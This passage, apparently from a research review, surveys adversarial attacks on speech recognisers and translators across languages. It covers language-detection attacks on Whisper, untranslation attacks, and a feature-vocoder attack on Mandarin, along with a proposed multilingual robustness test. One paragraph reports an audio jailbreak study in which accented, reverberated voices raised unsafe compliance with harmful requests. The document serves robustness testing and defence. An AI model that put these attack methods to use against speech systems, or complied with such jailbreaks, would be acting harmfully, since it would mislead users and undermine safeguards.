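In 2022, Olivier and Raj exploited Whisper's language detection. Their attack makes Whisper detect a wrong language, ℓ′, which amounts to

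minimise −log P(ℓ′ | x + δ) over δ, subject to a limit on the size of δ

Language detection is an easy target because the attacker has to change only one token, and that token influences all of the decoder's later output. Olivier and Raj report that this attack was enough to make Whisper completely mistranscribe sentences in low-resource languages. They also proposed a universal version, in which the same noise causes detection errors on many recordings. They tested the first Whisper models, but any recogniser that detects the language from the audio could have the same weakness.

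An operator who knows what language the speakers use can block this attack by setting the token by hand, but that doesn't guarantee that the decoder's output will match the token. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *When Translators Refuse to Translate* on speech translation systems, which turn speech in one language into text or speech in another. In their main example of what they call an untranslation attack, a system that should translate a French sentence as "You did very well" returns the French words instead.

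The attack works because the model already favours the source language. When translating "Hello world!" into French, for example, the decoder gives "Hello" a fairly high probability alongside "Bonjour". Wu, Liu and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training one model to both transcribe and translate, from training data that mixes languages, and from relying on a token as a prompt. They suggested this without testing the causes separately.

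The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time with a perturbation budget of 0.001. If this budget is the largest change allowed to any sample, the noise is at least 40 dB below speech with an RMS level of 0.1. A universal version, which appends one second of sound to the end of the recording, succeeded 79% of the time. Mixing a universal noise into the speech, as older attacks do, was ineffective.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also argue that translation models resist attacks on meaning. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack and ran it on 500 French and 500 German recordings, allowing changes of up to 0.01 per sample. The English translations changed, but their average similarity in meaning to the originals was about 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. For example, "Does your arm hurt you?" became "Is your arm hurting?" But the attack counted as successful once the first token changed, so success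 did not require altering the rest of the sentence. A stronger test would make the whole correct translation improbable. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) pursues a more ambitious goal, a translation whose meaning the attacker chooses, using either quiet noise or specially generated music.

WER can fail to show that a system's output is in the wrong language. If a speech translator accurately transcribes French speech instead of translating it, its WER against the French words is close to zero. A recogniser that should transcribe the French but instead translates it well into English has a WER close to 100%, even though its output preserves the meaning. The tester should therefore count outputs in the wrong language or script separately.

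This count would also help interpret the feature-vocoder attack. Liao and colleagues leave the language token out of their loss, so the attack isn't optimized to change the detected language. It could still do so as a side effect, and they don't report how often the output was in the wrong language.

### Mandarin under the feature-vocoder attack

Liao and colleagues used AISHELL-1, a collection of about 170 hours of speech, for their Mandarin tests. They fine-tuned Whisper-small on the development set to make the surrogate, and trained the defended models on the training set. The table gives CERs on the separate test set.

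| Attack | Undefended model | Average of four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29% | 5.6% |
| Muting prefix | 94.47% | 5.8% |
| SlothSpeech | 53.11% | 11.0% |
| PGD | 69.01% | 15.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 79.87% | 24.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 80.36% | 34.8% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 72.25% | 66.1% |

As in English, adversarial training greatly reduces the damage from added noise but barely affects the feature-vocoder attack. That attack outperforms MI-FGSM by 41 points and VMI-FGSM by 31, though the VMI-FGSM figures are in doubt.

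On clean Mandarin speech, the adversarially trained versions make fewer errors than the undefended model, whereas in English they make more. The Mandarin improvement probably comes from training on the AISHELL-1 training set, which is much larger than the development set, so these figures don't show how much the defence itself reduces accuracy in Mandarin.

Liao and colleagues don't say which languages their encoder and vocoder were trained on. WavLM-Large is an English model, and the HiFi-GAN vocoder that Baas and colleagues adapted to WavLM features was trained on LibriSpeech, which is also English. If Liao and colleagues used that vocoder or a similar one, both networks were processing a language they weren't trained on.

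Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words. "Mǎi" with a dipping tone means "buy", and "mài" with a falling tone means "sell". An English-trained vocoder that gets the pitch slightly wrong might only make English speech sound odd, but in Mandarin it might change the word. Resynthesis alone could therefore raise errors more in Mandarin than in English. The published results include no Mandarin resynthesis control, so we can't tell whether it does. The nearest figure, the 6.6% WER without the attack loss, is for English, and the AudioPure result on clean Mandarin is too inconsistent with the rest of the table to help.

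Resynthesis is unlikely to explain most of the damage. Even if the control had a CER of 25%, four times the rate on the original recordings, the attack would still add 47 points. But the perturbation might also change tones. If listeners also hear "mài" instead of "mǎi", then "sell" is the correct transcript. Liao and colleagues show one clip whose pitch contour survives the attack, which is encouraging but is little evidence about the rest. The volunteers' 5.47% is a word error rate, the measure Liao and colleagues use for English, so it probably doesn't cover Mandarin. Until Mandarin speakers write down what they hear, the 72% and 66% are good evidence that the transcripts changed but weaker evidence that the recogniser was wrong each time.

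### Comparing the damage in five languages

Nafez and colleagues tested more languages, but only with added noise. They chose Polish, Portuguese and Arabic for their main experiments because the languages differ in family and script but have similar amounts of data in Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. They fine-tuned each model on about 30 hours of recordings per language. They later added Finnish and Vietnamese, with only 2.5 and 2.3 hours for training. The table gives WERs for Whisper-medium, with noise computed on the public model at 27 dB.

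| Language | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: attacked | Increase in points | Attacked ÷ clean | TransferBreaker: clean | TransferBreaker: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 9.6% | 86.7% | 77.1 | 9.0 | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Portuguese | 12.5% | 83.6% | 71.1 | 6.7 | 15.1% | 21.7% |
| Arabic | 24.7% | 110.0% | 85.3 | 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Finnish | 15.8% | 96.3% | 80.5 | 6.1 | 17.6% | 26.0% |
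| Vietnamese | 20.7% | 94.3% | 73.6 | 4.6 | 22.1% | 34.6% |

Arabic has the largest increase in error rate when measured in percentage points, but the smallest when measured as a ratio. Polish errors multiply ninefold, the most of any language, although the increase in percentage points is only the third largest. The same results can therefore be cited to argue that Arabic speakers are the most affected or the least affected, depending on the measure.

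The increase in WER, in percentage points, describes the effect of an attack better than the ratio of attacked to clean WER, which makes an already poor recogniser look robust. If the clean WER is 50%, errors can't more than double unless the recogniser inserts extra words. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) use this increase to measure robustness in English and Spanish. They found noticeable differences between the two languages across 114 test conditions, including adversarial noise.

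The ranking also depends on the recogniser. This table gives the increase in points for the four fine-tuned models that Nafez and colleagues attacked.

| Recogniser | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 77.1 | 71.1 | 85.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 58.8 | 63.2 | 81.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 74.0 | 90.1 | 82.2 |
| MMS-1B | 75.1 | 83.7 | 72.6 |

Recognition of Arabic degrades most on both Whisper models but least on MMS-1B, while Portuguese degrades most on the two CTC models. CTC models tend to split words, which inflates WER, but Portuguese also has the largest increase in CER on those two models. Which language is most vulnerable depends on the recogniser, so a tester should report results for each combination of the two.

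TransferBreaker lowers Whisper-medium's WER under attack by 60 to 74 points across all five languages, but raises its WER on clean audio by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Polish and Portuguese are the only languages in which Nafez and colleagues tested an attacker who copies the defence, and Whisper-medium's WER rose to about 44% in those tests. They also describe Finnish and Vietnamese as extremely low-resource. That is true of the recordings used for fine-tuning, but Whisper had already been trained on 1,066 hours of Finnish, so the results may not carry over to a language such as Estonian, with 41 hours.

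Differences between languages also appear in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) had synthetic voices read harmful requests in six languages to five audio language models. They then added reverberation that was not tuned to mislead any particular model. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 2.0% to 17.6% in English and from 12.3% to 41.6% in German. The increase in percentage points was again larger in German (29 compared with 16), but the ratio was larger in English (about 9 compared with about 3).

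These figures measure whether a model complied, not whether it transcribed the words correctly. A model can comply with a request it understood perfectly, so the figures can't rank languages by recognition errors. English had the smallest average increase of the six languages, which is a reason not to rely on English alone. Without added effects, English requests succeeded more often when read by voices built for other languages (11.4%) than by voices trained on regional accents of English (2.5%). A test of one language should therefore include speakers with different accents.

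### Why error rates aren't comparable between languages

Languages pack different amounts of meaning into a word. "In my house" is three words in English and one in Finnish, "talossani". One wrong letter gives a WER of 33% in English and 100% in Finnish, while the CERs are similar, at 9% and 11%. If each letter is wrong with probability c, independently of the others, a word of k letters contains an error with probability

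1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If a recogniser gets 2% of characters wrong, and the errors are independent, it gets about 10% of five-letter words and 18% of ten-letter words wrong. Two recognisers with the same character error rate can therefore have very different word error rates (WERs) if their languages differ in word length.

Spelling conventions add to the problem because a spoken sentence can have more than one valid spelling. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of such spellings and scored one against the other, which would give an error of zero if the measure were perfect.

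| Difference between the two spellings | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Māori, one word written as two | 40% | 4.2% |
| Malayalam, words joined or separate | 75% | 9.1% |
| Japanese, one word in a different script | 100% | 9.5% |
| Chinese, simplified or traditional characters | 100% | 37.5% |

Thennal and colleagues recommend CER as the main measure for multilingual work. They asked 20 people per language to rate four recognisers' transcripts of 50 recordings, then compared the resulting rankings with those from WER and CER. CER agreed better with the human rankings in all three languages, with correlations of 0.75 versus 0.70 for WER in English, 0.51 versus 0.47 in Malayalam, and 0.46 versus 0.41 in Arabic.

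This is good evidence for using CER to compare transcripts within a language. It doesn't establish that a CER of 20% is equally bad in two languages, because the raters compared only transcripts of the same sentence. A Chinese character usually stands for a syllable, while a Polish letter often stands for a single sound, so the same CER can represent very different losses. Liao and colleagues' 66% CER in Mandarin and 70% WER in English therefore don't show in which language the attack does more damage.

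CER also treats all wrong characters alike. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) points out that CER can't isolate tone errors, which account for a substantial part of the character errors in the paper's tests. A separate tone error rate would be particularly useful for assessing attacks that use a vocoder, since these can alter pitch.

Text normalisation creates further differences between languages. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) notes that researchers widely use Whisper's normaliser, although it does only basic processing outside English. Converting number words to digits is much harder in Polish, for instance, because the words change form with grammar. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) describes a worse problem in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other languages with Indic scripts, where the normaliser replaces vowel signs with spaces.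 The Hindi words "din" (day) and "dān" (gift) then become identical, so an attack that changed one into the other would not affect the error rate.

### The languages nobody has tested

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had served before. Liao and colleagues tested the feature-vocoder attack in only two languages, English and Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues tested T-SemAttack in the same two.

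After release, users can extend one version of Omnilingual ASR to a new language by supplying a handful of transcribed recordings along with the speech they want transcribed. The developers can't test such a language in advance, and the result may depend on which examples the user supplies. Anyone testing robustness should therefore keep the examples fixed during a test, then repeat it with a different set.

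Keren and colleagues also released CTC recognisers and recognisers with a language-model decoder that start from the same family of pre-trained encoders. A tester could attack both kinds in the same languages. If both did badly in a language, the tester would first suspect the encoder, and if only one did, the decoder.

Some languages will be hard to test. Liang and colleagues excluded those in which Whisper's WER on clean speech exceeded 60%, because the output was too poor to analyse. In such a language, an attack has few correct words left to change, so a small increase in errors is not a sign of robustness.

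### A minimal multilingual test

A small test can use FLEURS, a collection of recordings with parallel content. According to *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization* (2026), this allows more controlled comparisons than unrelated recordings do. Six languages would cover most of the difficulties described here:

| Language | What it adds |
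|---|---|
| English | A link to published results |
| Mandarin | Tones, and writing without spaces |
| Arabic | A script that usually leaves out short vowels |
| Hindi | Vowel signs that a careless normaliser deletes |
| Finnish | Long words with many endings |
| Estonian | Similar word structure to Finnish, but far less training data in Whisper |

If the attack does much more damage in Estonian than in Finnish, word structure is an unlikely explanation, and the amount of training data becomes the leading one.

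Using the same 200 sentences in each language would give 1,200 recordings. Each needs five versions: the original, the resynthesis control, the feature-vocoder attack, PGD noise at 27 dB, and noise at the same level computed to change the detected language. At Liao and colleagues' speed, the feature-vocoder attack would take about 3.3 hours on one graphics processor. The recogniser should transcribe every version twice, once with the correct language token and once detecting the language itself, for 12,000 transcriptions. The difference between the two runs measures how much of the damage comes from language detection.

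The tester should run the resynthesis control first. If it raises the CER by more than a few points in some language, the tester should find a vocoder trained on that language before running the attack. Ten native speakers per language should then each transcribe 20 controls and 20 adversarial clips, with no sentence repeated for the same listener. Together they can cover all 200 sentences, once as a control and once as an adversarial clip.

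For each language, the tester should report WER and CER for every version, the increase in points, and the number of outputs in the wrong language or script. None of these measures allows a fair ranking of languages. To compare languages, the tester can mark the names, numbers and negations in the English text, find their equivalents in the parallel sentences in the other five languages, and have native speakers check how many each transcript preserves. Losing 40% of the numbers is the same loss in Finnish as in English, however many words or characters each language uses to write them.
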